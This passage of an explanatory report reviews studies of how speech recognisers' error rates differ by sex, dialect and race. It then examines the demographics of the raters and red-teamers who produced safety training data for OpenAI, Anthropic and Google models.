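| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points | 0.003 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points | 0.10 |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 points | 0.11 |

The biggest change came when the share of women in the training data rose from zero to 30 percent. Women's error rate fell from 14.7 to 10.9 percent, the same rate as for the recogniser trained only on women. Some of that fall may come from the larger training set, since men's error rate also dropped a little. Going from 30 to 50 percent did not lower women's error rate, and the gap narrowed because the recogniser got worse on men.

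The training set with 30 percent women is the closest test of TIMIT's own mix. Moving from that set to an even split reduced the gap from 2.6 to 1.9 points, and even this reduction may be due to chance. Garnerin and colleagues also built two more 50/50 training sets with different selections of readers, which gave gaps of 2.1 and 1.5 points. The overall error rates for these two sets were 9.3 and 7.7 percent, a statistically significant difference. The overall rates for the sets with 30, 50 and 70 percent women didn't differ significantly. For the overall score, the choice of individual readers seems to have mattered more than how many of them were women.

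People can cite this study for two conclusions that sound contradictory. In the abstract, the team describes the recogniser as robust to gender imbalance, but they also report a significant male advantage when women read 30 percent of the books. Both are accurate, because the first is about the overall error rate and the second is about the difference between the sexes. A gap that was significant at 30 percent and not at 50 doesn't show that balance removed it, because the team used a strict threshold of 0.01 and didn't test whether the gaps differed from one another. Several of the 87 books also share a reader, so the *p*-values are less reliable than they look.

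Many later recognisers first train on audio without transcripts, and the mix of speakers could matter at that stage too. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) trained two such models on 100-hour sets that ranged from all male to all female. They drew at least three random samples for each mix and kept the later training stage the same. The single-sex sets usually gave the worst results. Adding a small amount of speech from the other sex could make a model perform as well as one trained on balanced data, or better. Where a gap between men and women appeared, Meng and colleagues report that 10 to 20 percent female speech was enough to close it.

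In the same study, training a model on audio played at double speed raised its phone error rate from 49.6 to 65.4 percent. Developers wouldn't train a real product this way, but the result shows that these models are sensitive to properties of speech that a count of men and women doesn't measure.

*A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022) describes a similar experiment in French with wav2vec 2.0, a widely used model that is also first trained on untranscribed audio. The researchers trained versions on speech from men only, women only and mixtures of the two. The relative gap between results for women and men did not differ much between the balanced and single-sex versions, so the mix at this first stage seems to have had little effect on it.

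### How much of the difference is noise

The most detailed set of proportions comes from ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*. They took the small version of Whisper and gave it further training on eleven LibriSpeech mixes of 2,671 recordings each. Before this extra training, its word error rate on their test was 11.7 percent for women and 9.1 percent for men. Afterwards the rates were as follows:

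| Women in the extra training | Errors on women | Errors on men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where extra training on men alone almost eliminated the gap by helping women more than men. The most likely reason is that Whisper's original training data already included a lot of women's speech. The model may have needed more training on audiobooks, which men's recordings could provide just as well as women's.

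ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that training speech with 60 to 70 percent women gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Their evidence for this is weak, because they trained on each mix only once and ran no significance tests. The overall error rate rose from 7.6 percent with 70 percent women to 9.9 percent with 80 percent, and there is no obvious reason why such a small change in the mix should raise errors so much. They also write that more women in the training speech generally helped women, but a straight line through the eleven error rates for women is almost flat. The line for men rises by about one point as the share of women goes from 0 to 100 percent.

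Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* that a single training run can be very misleading. They trained the same speech model six times on the same 460 hours of LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, which settles arbitrary matters such as the order of the recordings. The six versions' error rates on LibriSpeech were within 0.04 points of one another, but on a different collection that records speakers' ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.7 points. Testing only on LibriSpeech would not have revealed this variation.

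Ginjala and colleagues used this variation to set a rule of thumb. For gender, they divide the higher error rate by the lower one and suggest that this ratio must differ by more than 0.53 between two single-run systems to be distinguishable from the effect of the seed. In the eleven mixes above, the ratio ranges only from about 1.01 to 1.25. This comparison is rough because the threshold comes from a different model, and Ginjala and colleagues warn against applying it to other systems. It still suggests that the differences used to look for an ideal percentage of women were mostly noise.

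Researchers can still find real differences by gender. When Ginjala and colleagues changed how much their model compressed the audio, compression accounted for 87.5 percent of the variation in the gender gap and the seed for 9.4 percent. The seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the ethnicity gap. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech also reduced the seed's influence. An experiment that varies the share of women in the training speech could therefore give a clear answer if researchers trained a model on each mix several times.

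### Adding and removing dialects

Irish suits a test of dialect balance because it has three main dialects (Ulster, Connacht and Munster) and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained twelve recognisers on different mixtures of the three. They began with 16 hours of read speech from each dialect, plus five hours from non-native speakers, then removed speech or added 30 hours of mostly conversational broadcasts. The table gives word error rates for nine of the twelve.

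| Training speech | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 11 hours each | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| No Ulster | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| No Connacht | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| No Munster | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |
| Balanced, 16 hours each | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 30 extra hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 30 extra hours of Connacht | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| 30 extra hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
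| Balanced, 46 hours each | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

The first four rows use about the same total amount of speech, so they isolate the effect of leaving a dialect out. Ulster speakers lost 13.0 points when their dialect was missing, Munster speakers lost 12.1, and Connacht speakers lost only 4.9. The Ulster and Munster losses are about as large as those for women and men when their own sex was missing from the training speech of the simplest TIMIT recognisers.

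Balancing the training speech by dialect didn't produce equal error rates. Ulster had the highest error rate and Munster the lowest with all three balanced sets, although Connacht and Munster were nearly equal with the smallest. Adding 30 hours of Ulster speech gave that dialect almost three times as much training material as either of the others, but it still had the highest error rate.

Part of the reason may be that training on one dialect can improve recognition of another. Connacht lies between Munster and Ulster, and its speakers gained slightly more from extra Munster speech than from extra Connacht speech. Neither of the other dialects was as close to Ulster's, so an equal number of hours for each dialect could leave Ulster speakers with less useful training material. This doesn't explain why Munster did best, since removing Connacht's recordings raised Munster's error rate by only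 0.6 points.

Lonergan and colleagues responded by planning to collect more Ulster speech, so the dialects would no longer have equal amounts of training speech but their error rates would be closer. Their test set was only two and a half hours long. They also left out the language model that would normally correct unlikely word sequences, because they worried that the available Irish text might itself favour one dialect. All the error rates are so high because that model was missing.

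Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on TIMIT's eight regions, or even published a recogniser's error rates by region. The closest results are those from Indian listeners. In the same study, Singh and colleagues also ran three recognisers on the American recordings, but they broke down the results by sentence difficulty rather than region.

Those recognisers do show how much the words in the training data matter. One was trained on American voices from LibriSpeech, and its language model learned likely word sequences from the same audiobooks. Adding TIMIT's own text to the language model cut the word error rate on the easiest sentences from 13.2 percent to 2.8 percent, although the training voices stayed the same. This gain is unrealistically large because the added text included the test sentences. But a group whose grammar is rare in the training text, as the habitual "be" is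 in TIMIT, could lose accuracy for a similar reason.

### Groups that stay behind whatever the mix

Research on the layers of speech models gives another reason to doubt that the number of training speakers from each group explains every gap. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) attached a very simple recogniser to each layer of models trained on untranscribed audio. Differences between groups appeared from the first layer and generally grew as the layers became more useful for recognition. Further training on transcribed speech barely changed them. Children and non-native speakers of English did worst, while the difference between men and women was negligible.

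One of the models was first trained only on French, yet it also gave worse results for non-native speakers of English. Its French training included no speech from native speakers of American English, so a surplus of such speech can't have caused the gap at that stage. However, the simple recognisers attached to the model's layers were trained on English recordings, which might have contained more native than non-native speech.

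A second study from the same group, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), addresses much of that loophole. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify individual speech sounds from the models' internal numbers. Some classifiers learned from a single group, such as children, and others from the same total number of speakers divided equally among groups. In the layers that worked best, the classifiers did better on native speakers, adults and white speakers, whichever group they had learned from. Balanced training was almost always best overall, but it left gaps of about 3 to 4 percent by age and 4 to 8 percent among native, Latino and Asian speakers. The gap between men and women was below 1 percent in all six models.

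The study distinguishes two ways a model can fail a group. In the first, the model's internal numbers for a sound are consistently shifted for that group. A classifier can learn the shift from examples, so more recordings should help. In the second, the numbers for the group's sounds are more scattered and overlap with those for other sounds. More examples of the same kind would then help much less, because there is no single correct set of values to learn.

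Both problems occurred, but scatter mattered more. Training classifiers on children alone helped no one, including children, as one would expect if children's sounds are simply more spread out. In some models, Latino and Asian speakers gained a little from training on speakers of their own ethnicity. African American speakers showed no measurable gain, but only 98 people in the data had an ethnicity label, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

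These classifiers change only the last step of recognition. Most of the underlying models had already been trained on tens of thousands of hours of audio, and the researchers didn't retrain them on more speech from children or African American speakers. Retraining might make the models' representations of those groups' sounds less scattered. The models were also fairly small by current standards, with at most about 300 million parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

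## Error rates of working speech recognisers by sex and dialect

Experiments on the training mix show how much a shortage of recordings can matter, but they don't measure the gaps in the recognisers people use. Those systems were mostly trained on speech other than TIMIT's. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, was trained on about 5,500 hours of volunteer recordings, audiobooks, telephone calls and public radio. Google, Apple, Amazon and other companies disclose little about whose voices they train on.

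An outsider can play recordings of two groups to a commercial recogniser and compare the error rates. This measures the accuracy gap but can't by itself show the cause. The group with more errors may have had fewer recordings in the training data, but it may also have talked faster, used worse microphones or discussed subjects with harder words.

### Men and women

Studies disagree on whether speech recognisers make more errors for women than for men. Patel and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that most studies reported more errors for women, while some found no significant difference and others found fewer.

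Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005) is one of the studies that found fewer recognition errors for women than for men, in conversational English. The likely explanation, given in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), is that men tend to talk more informally, with shorter, more reduced pronunciations and more hesitations.

Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, found that YouTube's captions had a higher word error rate for women than for men. Tatman used "accent challenge" videos, in which people say where they are from and read out a list of words that vary by dialect, such as "caramel" and "aunt", from eight men and eight women in each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. The gap was largest among speakers from New Zealand and New England, and no region showed a reliable advantage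 for women. Scots had the highest error rate overall.

The gap between the sexes was 3.5 times its standard error. With 40 speakers of each sex, this gives the size of the gap relative to $s$, the standard deviation between individual speakers:

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{s} = 3.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{40}} \approx 0.8$$

That is a fairly large difference, but many women had lower error rates than some of the men. The task was also unusually hard, because the words were in a list and the recogniser couldn't use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one, as it normally would.

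To test whether women's higher pitch caused the gap, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list and made six copies with the pitch shifted up or down. YouTube made only nine errors in 434 words across the seven versions, and pitch had no significant effect. The test doesn't rule pitch out, because the recording was so clear that there were hardly any errors to compare.

In the same year, Tatman and Kasten tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on people reading a short passage. Patel and colleagues list the study among those that found no significant difference between the sexes. Ngueajio and Washington (2022), in *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, are less consistent. They include gender among the disparities the study found, but later write that the accent-challenge result contradicts the study's result.

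The study reportedly had 22 men and 17 women, too few to check the accent-challenge result reliably. The standard error of the gap would be about $0.32s$, so a true gap of $0.8s$ would be only about 2.4 standard errors wide. A study of this size would miss such a gap about a third of the time, so failing to find it is weak evidence that it had gone away.

In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on up to 19 languages in three collections of recordings, two of people reading aloud and one of speeches in the European Parliament. Which sex they transcribed more accurately varied by language, collection and model. On average, both models did better on women in two of the three collections, including the parliamentary speeches.

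The team then tested whether pitch, loudness and speaking rate explained the gaps. Men and women differed in these traits in most of the collections, but the differences rarely matched the gaps. Together, the three traits explained on average 3 percent of the variation in error rate between individual sentences. Word choice didn't explain the gaps either.

Some of the gaps may be less certain than they look, because the team drew 1,000 random subsamples of the recordings and ran a significance test that treated each one as a fresh measurement. Drawing more subsamples would make even a tiny gap significant without adding any speakers.

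Attanasio and colleagues also compared men with people who described themselves as neither male nor female, in five languages. SeamlessM4T's error rate in English was 39 percent higher for this group than for men, while Whisper's was the same for both. There were only 8 to 86 recordings per language, so these figures are very rough.

The conflict has several plausible explanations. Speaking style could explain the results from conversation, but not those from the French broadcasts that Garnerin and colleagues studied, where recognition was worse for women in spontaneous speech and the gap also depended on the speaker's role. Recording quality could have affected Tatman's results, because each person supplied one video made with their own equipment. The share of women in the training data probably matters too, but outsiders usually don't know it.

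### Black and white speakers

The gap by race is larger and more consistent. Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, the collection that Martin used to study the habitual "be". The white speakers came from a similar project in California. The team cut the interviews into short clips and picked 2,141 from each group, matched for the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. These are the average word error rates over the five systems:

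| Speakers | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 41% | 21% | 20 points |
| Women | 30% | 17% | 13 points |
| All | 35% | 19% | 16 points |

Every system made nearly twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, 27 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45 and 23 percent. More than half the words were wrong in 23 percent of the transcripts of Black speakers, compared with 1.6 percent of the transcripts of white speakers.

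The error rate also varied widely among Black speakers. The median was 38 percent in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, 31 percent in Washington, DC, and 20 percent in Rochester, New York. Rochester's rate was close to the 18 percent for white speakers in Sacramento.

To find out why error rates differed, a linguist counted the features of African American English in each of 150 clips and divided by the number of words to get a density. A 13-word clip from Princeville that included "it done changed name" had five features, a density of 0.38. Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. Men's speech had a higher density than women's, which may help explain the 11-point gap in error rates between Black men and Black women. These results suggest that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect, which Black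 Americans use to very different degrees.

The comparison has some weaknesses. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East, so region could account for part of the gap. The Princeville interviews were also older than the rest and were on cassette tape. Tape can't explain the high error rate in Washington, though, where the recordings were digital.

### Pronunciation and grammar

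A recogniser could fail on African American English because of its sounds, its grammar or both. Koenecke and colleagues separated the two by finding 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both used. Only the way people said the words could differ within each pair.

| System | Errors on Black speakers | Errors on white speakers |
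|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Averaged over the five systems, the rates are 19.4 and 9.6 percent, still a ratio of about two to one. Koenecke and colleagues call the gap equally large, which is true of the ratio, but in percentage points it shrank from 16 to about 10 because both groups' error rates were lower on these phrases.

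The test is good evidence that differences in pronunciation, including rhythm and pitch, can produce a wide gap without differences in grammar. It can't rule out an effect of grammar, because a phrase that both groups use is unlikely to contain grammar that only one of them uses.

Koenecke and colleagues looked for a grammar problem in other ways. About 99 percent of the words that each group spoke were in Google's vocabulary, so unfamiliar words were not the cause. The companies don't publish the language models that help their recognisers predict the next word, so the team used three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, at least partly because those speakers used fewer different words. But the models gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor", so an average over whole interviews can hide trouble with particular constructions.

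In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), Martin and Tang studied one such construction, the habitual "be". They hand-sorted every "be" spoken by Black speakers in over 100 hours of the same African American interviews into 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others. The habitual "be" in "I be in my office by 7:30" sounds just like the "be" in "I'll be in my office by 7:30", so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from the sound of the word.

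| Recogniser | Habitual "be" correct | Other "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSpeech | 8.0% | 39.2% |

These results are for clips that end at the speaker's next pause. When the recognisers were given the speaker's whole turn, Google's accuracy on the habitual "be" fell slightly, to 28.5 percent, so more context didn't solve the problem. The difference also remained after Martin and Tang allowed for speaking rate, background noise and errors in nearby words.

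Errors were also more common on words near a habitual "be". Google's error rate on the words just before it was 55 percent, compared with 37 percent before other uses of "be". Much of this gap seems to come from the missed "be" itself. After the team controlled for whether the recogniser got "be" right, the remaining effect was small, and in several comparisons it wasn't significant.

DeepSpeech's training data included Switchboard, Fisher and LibriSpeech, three of the four collections in which Martin found that the habitual "be" was rare. This is about the closest the evidence comes to linking a known shortage in training data to a particular error, but nobody tested the link by adding more examples and retraining the recogniser.

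The findings on pronunciation and grammar are compatible because distinctive sounds come up far more often than distinctive grammar. The clips in which the linguist counted features averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. A recogniser could therefore get nearly every habitual "be" wrong without much effect on its overall word error rate. Yet transcribing "I be" as "I'll be", which counts as only one wrong word, turns a statement about the speaker's routine into a statement about a plan.

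### Sex and dialect together

A speech recogniser can be more accurate for women in one dialect and for men in another. Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, transcribed 13 hours of podcasts in Standard American English, African American English, Chicano English (a dialect that began among Mexican Americans) and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. They tested several open recognisers on these podcasts and on recordings from the African American interviews and the European Parliament. The table gives word error rates for HuBERT, which learned to transcribe from audiobooks, and for the largest version of Whisper they tested.

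| Test speech | HuBERT, men | HuBERT, women | Whisper, men | Whisper, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American podcasts | 22.5% | 32.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| African American English podcasts | 57.5% | 31.8% | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| Chicano English podcasts | 46.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% | 27.5% |
| Spanglish podcasts | 59.7% | 32.1% | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| African American English interviews | 42.5% | 32.9% | 20.3% | 15.2% |
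| European Parliament | 15.6% | 16.5% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Both recognisers did better on men in Standard American podcasts and better on women in the other three dialects. On speech from the European Parliament, error rates for men and women were almost the same. Each recogniser's training was the same for every test, so the overall share of female speech in its training data can't explain why it did better on men in one test and on women in another.

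The podcast figures for the three minority dialects are uncertain because they come from only nine or ten speakers of each dialect, and because men and women used language differently in the podcasts. The transcribers noted some switching between varieties in 87 percent of the African American English podcasts with women and in none of those with men. For Chicano English and Spanglish, they noted it in all the women's podcasts and none of the men's. Spanglish consists of switching between languages, so it is odd that they noted none in the men's Spanglish podcasts, and the labels may be unreliable.

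The finding for African American English is firmer because recognisers also made fewer errors on women in the interviews, which had about 400 recordings of each sex. Koenecke and colleagues found the same, although both teams drew on the same collection of interviews. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites Harris and colleagues as finding that recognisers did worst on women who speak minority dialects, but the error rates show the reverse.

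Some of the highest error rates come from a fault in Whisper, whose smaller versions sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, in one case "Yeah, yeah" more than 30 times. Every repeated word counts as an insertion, which is how one small version reached an error rate of 171 percent on men speaking Spanglish. A few such failures can dominate the average for a small group.

### Four ethnic groups from one region

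*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the main weakness of the five-company study by taking all its speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The 16 speakers were two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, Chicano and Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State). Everyone read words inside the same phrase, "write … today", so grammar couldn't differ.

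| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The average error rate for African American speakers was about a third higher than for white speakers, a much narrower gap than in the interviews. The gap may be narrower partly because all the speakers were from one region, and partly because people tend to speak carefully when reading word lists. Chicano speakers had the highest average error rate, mainly because of IBM's system. Each group had only four people, so one unusual speaker could change the comparison. Scott and colleagues ran these tests in 2022, so the companies have had years to update their systems.

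The team trace the gaps to how speakers pronounce particular vowels, such as saying "pen" like "pin" or keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct. The evidence for this is thin. They give counts for three pronunciation features, which together coincided with only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors on African American speakers, so something else must account for nearly all the rest.

### Traits that TIMIT labelled and groups it left out

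TIMIT's makers organised the corpus by region and sex, but more recent measurements suggest that the widest gaps are elsewhere. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, from June 2026, covers two models that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. One of its test sets has Americans from six regions, much like TIMIT's, and two groups of non-native speakers, labelled Latino and Asian, who live anywhere in the country. All the speakers read aloud in quiet conditions.

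For ZIPA, the more accurate model, the phone error rates of men and women differed by 0.1 points. The six regions differed from one another by at most about 1.1 points. The Latino group's error rate was 6.2 to 7.3 points higher than the regions', and the Asian group's was 2.9 to 4.0 points higher. The other model, WhisperIPA, showed the same pattern with slightly wider gaps. On both models, Southerners had a slightly higher error rate than speakers from the other five regions. They were also among the TIMIT speakers whom Indian listeners found hardest to understand.

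The researchers also compared men and women in three other collections and found only one significant difference. ZIPA's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women than for men speaking Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. On the same recordings, WhisperIPA made more errors on men.

The gaps for non-native speakers are probably somewhat overstated, because a program produced the reference transcriptions by converting written words into standard pronunciations. If someone pronounces a word in a nonstandard way and the model transcribes it accurately, the result still counts as an error. Even when confusions between similar sounds didn't count as errors, the Latino group's gap was 3.9 to 4.7 points, so the standard references can't easily explain all of it.

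An earlier test of home devices gave a similar ranking. According to Ngueajio and Washington, the *Washington Post* had 100 people in 20 American cities give the devices thousands of voice commands. Google's speaker was 3 percent less likely to respond accurately to people with Southern accents than to those with Western ones. The devices understood people whose first language was Spanish 6 percent less often than people who grew up in California or Washington State.

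TIMIT's speaker file records race, yet the five-company study found a wide racial gap, so the gaps are not simply wide for traits TIMIT left unlabelled and narrow for those it labelled. Whether anyone recruited and tested speakers with a trait in mind seems to matter more than whether the trait had a label. TIMIT's makers sought speakers from every region but left non-native speakers off the disc. The pattern is loose, since today's systems learned from other data and the studies used different kinds of speech.

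### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Even with complete results, researchers can disagree about which system is fairest. Patel and colleagues compared five Dutch recognisers on native children, native teenagers, non-native teenagers, non-native adults and older people, all talking to a machine. The table shows three of the five. The first was trained on about 430 hours of Dutch speech, and the second on the same speech plus altered copies, for example at different speeds. The third was a small version of Whisper with no extra training.

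| Measure | Dutch speech | Dutch speech plus altered copies | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, best-served group | 38.6% | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Error rate, worst-served group | 59.4% | 54.4% | 73.1% |
| Average gap from best-served group | 13.2 points | 18.7 points | 18.9 points |
| The same gap, as a share of the best group's rate | 34% | 71% | 46% |
| Average gap from standard speakers | 25.5 points | 21.5 points | 1.6 points |

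Whisper had the widest average gap of all five systems when gaps were measured in percentage points from the best-served group. It had by far the narrowest when they were measured from standard speakers, meaning native adults on the telephone. The second gap was narrow because Whisper did badly on standard speakers, with an error rate of 54.1 percent, compared with 23.7 and 19.9 percent for the other two systems in the table. A company could therefore make its product look fairer by making it worse for the people it serves best.

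The relative gap that Patel and colleagues recommend also has a drawback. By that measure, the system trained with altered copies was the most biased of the five, even though it had the lowest error rate for all five groups, including non-native adults. It looks biased because teenagers gained even more than the other groups.

### What errors cost the people who speak

Error rates also don't measure how much harm a mistake does. A wrong word in a caption may be a nuisance, but Koenecke and colleagues point out that employers use speech recognition to assess job interviews and that courts could use it to transcribe proceedings.

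Liang and Wassink asked 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson about their experiences with voice technology. All spoke varieties of English that speech data tend to underrepresent, including African American English and the English of Native American communities. Most felt that the technology ignored their cultural background and that they had to keep adjusting their speech to make it work, by switching to a more standard way of talking or pronouncing words with exaggerated care. Many said that the systems weren't made for people like them, but often blamed themselves when recognition failed. Most were still willing to help improve the technology.

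Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Ngueajio and Washington describe a two-week study of 30 African Americans, 90 percent of whom reported changing how they spoke so that a device would understand them.

Neither Liang and Wassink's survey nor the two-week study included a comparison group of standard American English speakers. Such speakers also repeat themselves to their phones, so it's hard to say how much of the frustration comes from dialect. Liang and Wassink recruited partly by word of mouth and on a university campus, so their percentages may not hold for these communities as a whole.

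The adjustments also make accuracy gaps harder to measure. If people switch to a more standard variety when they talk to a device, a company that checks its error rates on recordings of real use will find a narrower gap than if everyone spoke naturally. Those recordings will also leave out people who have given up on voice assistants. Liang and Wassink cite a study by Pospisil and colleagues in which about 76 percent of those who found voice assistants too much trouble said they would never go back to them.

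## Who writes and judges safety data, and who uses the models

TIMIT's speaker file lets anyone work out who is missing from the corpus. The argument from speech to safety needs similar records, because its fourth premise is that the people who write and rate safety data and attack the models differ from the people who use them. Testing that premise requires a list of contributors and a list of users. Developers have published parts of the contributor list.

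### OpenAI's raters

OpenAI surveyed the raters who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment in training a model on people's preferences. The raters came from a range of countries and ethnic groups but were more likely to be white and American. The researchers wrote that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect.

Two years later, most of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey were neither white nor American. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, and 19 raters answered it, according to OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

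The published percentages fit only if 18 of the 19 answered the questions on gender and nationality. Those 18 were nine men, eight women and one person who chose "nonbinary / other". Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, with one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree.

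Unlike TIMIT, this pool was nearly balanced by sex, but it was young and highly educated. It was also so small that one person changes any figure by about five percentage points, and roughly half the raters didn't answer. The published results don't include which languages the raters spoke.

The survey's categories also fit the respondents poorly. The list of ethnicities has no South Asian option, and ten of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian", probably including some of the Bangladeshis. OpenAI describes the raters as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia, but Bangladesh is in South Asia.

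For legal reasons, OpenAI could not choose contractors by nationality or sex. It instead asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and used their answers in its selection. It also tested how well applicants flagged sensitive speech, ranked answers and wrote their own, with flexible cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. An agreement cutoff tends to exclude people who judge differently, so a pool with ten nationalities can have a narrower range of opinion than that number suggests.

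A count of raters leaves out the people who wrote their instructions, who also made many of the judgements. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order. The evaluation instructions defined harm and listed examples. For borderline cases, they suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They also warned raters not to assume that "football" meant American football.

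### Anthropic's first large red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 Americans whom Anthropic paid to try to get its experimental chatbots to produce something offensive or harmful. Anthropic recruited 307 of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 from Upwork. Each conversation usually lasted one to four exchanges. At every turn the chatbot offered two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one.

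Those picks trained a reward model, which Anthropic used to make chatbots safer. The same people wrote the attacks and judged the results. Anthropic chose not to define "harmful" for them because it considered harmfulness subjective, so their own standards shaped the data more directly than those of OpenAI's raters did.

Of the 324 people, 115 filled in a demographic survey. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and only two were 65 or older. Nearly two thirds had a college degree.

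These are counts of people, but the work was very unevenly shared. About 50 people wrote some 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously and couldn't match answers to attacks, so nobody knows who the busiest 50 were. Women could have been half of the red team and written far more or far less than half of the attacks. Counting speakers in the French broadcasts was misleading for the same reason.

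Anthropic also checked whether people agreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for the matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. Without the attacker, kappa for success or failure rose to 0.55. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means they agree in about 78 percent of cases.

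A speech recogniser's word error rate is measured against a transcript, and careful listeners can mostly agree on what someone said. Red-teaming has no such reference. If different people would label the same conversation differently, the choice of labellers can change the data. A kappa statistic measures how much labellers agree, but it can't show whether their disagreements follow sex, ethnicity or country.

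### Other documented pools

Google had 116 people judge the safety of answers from its chatbot LaMDA, described in *LaMDA* (2022). Women were 37 percent of them, so their representation ratio would be about 0.74 if half of the users were women. People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. The researchers acknowledged that their workers might not fully reflect the user base, and suggested recruiting more broadly or applying a statistical correction in future work.

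*STAR* (2024) describes a red team with a different ethnic mix. Its members spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours labelling the results. About 24 percent were Black, 13 percent Hispanic, 7 percent Asian and 55 percent white, and some people chose more than one group. The researchers also recorded gender, age, religion and disability. For logistical reasons, every participant lived in the United States.

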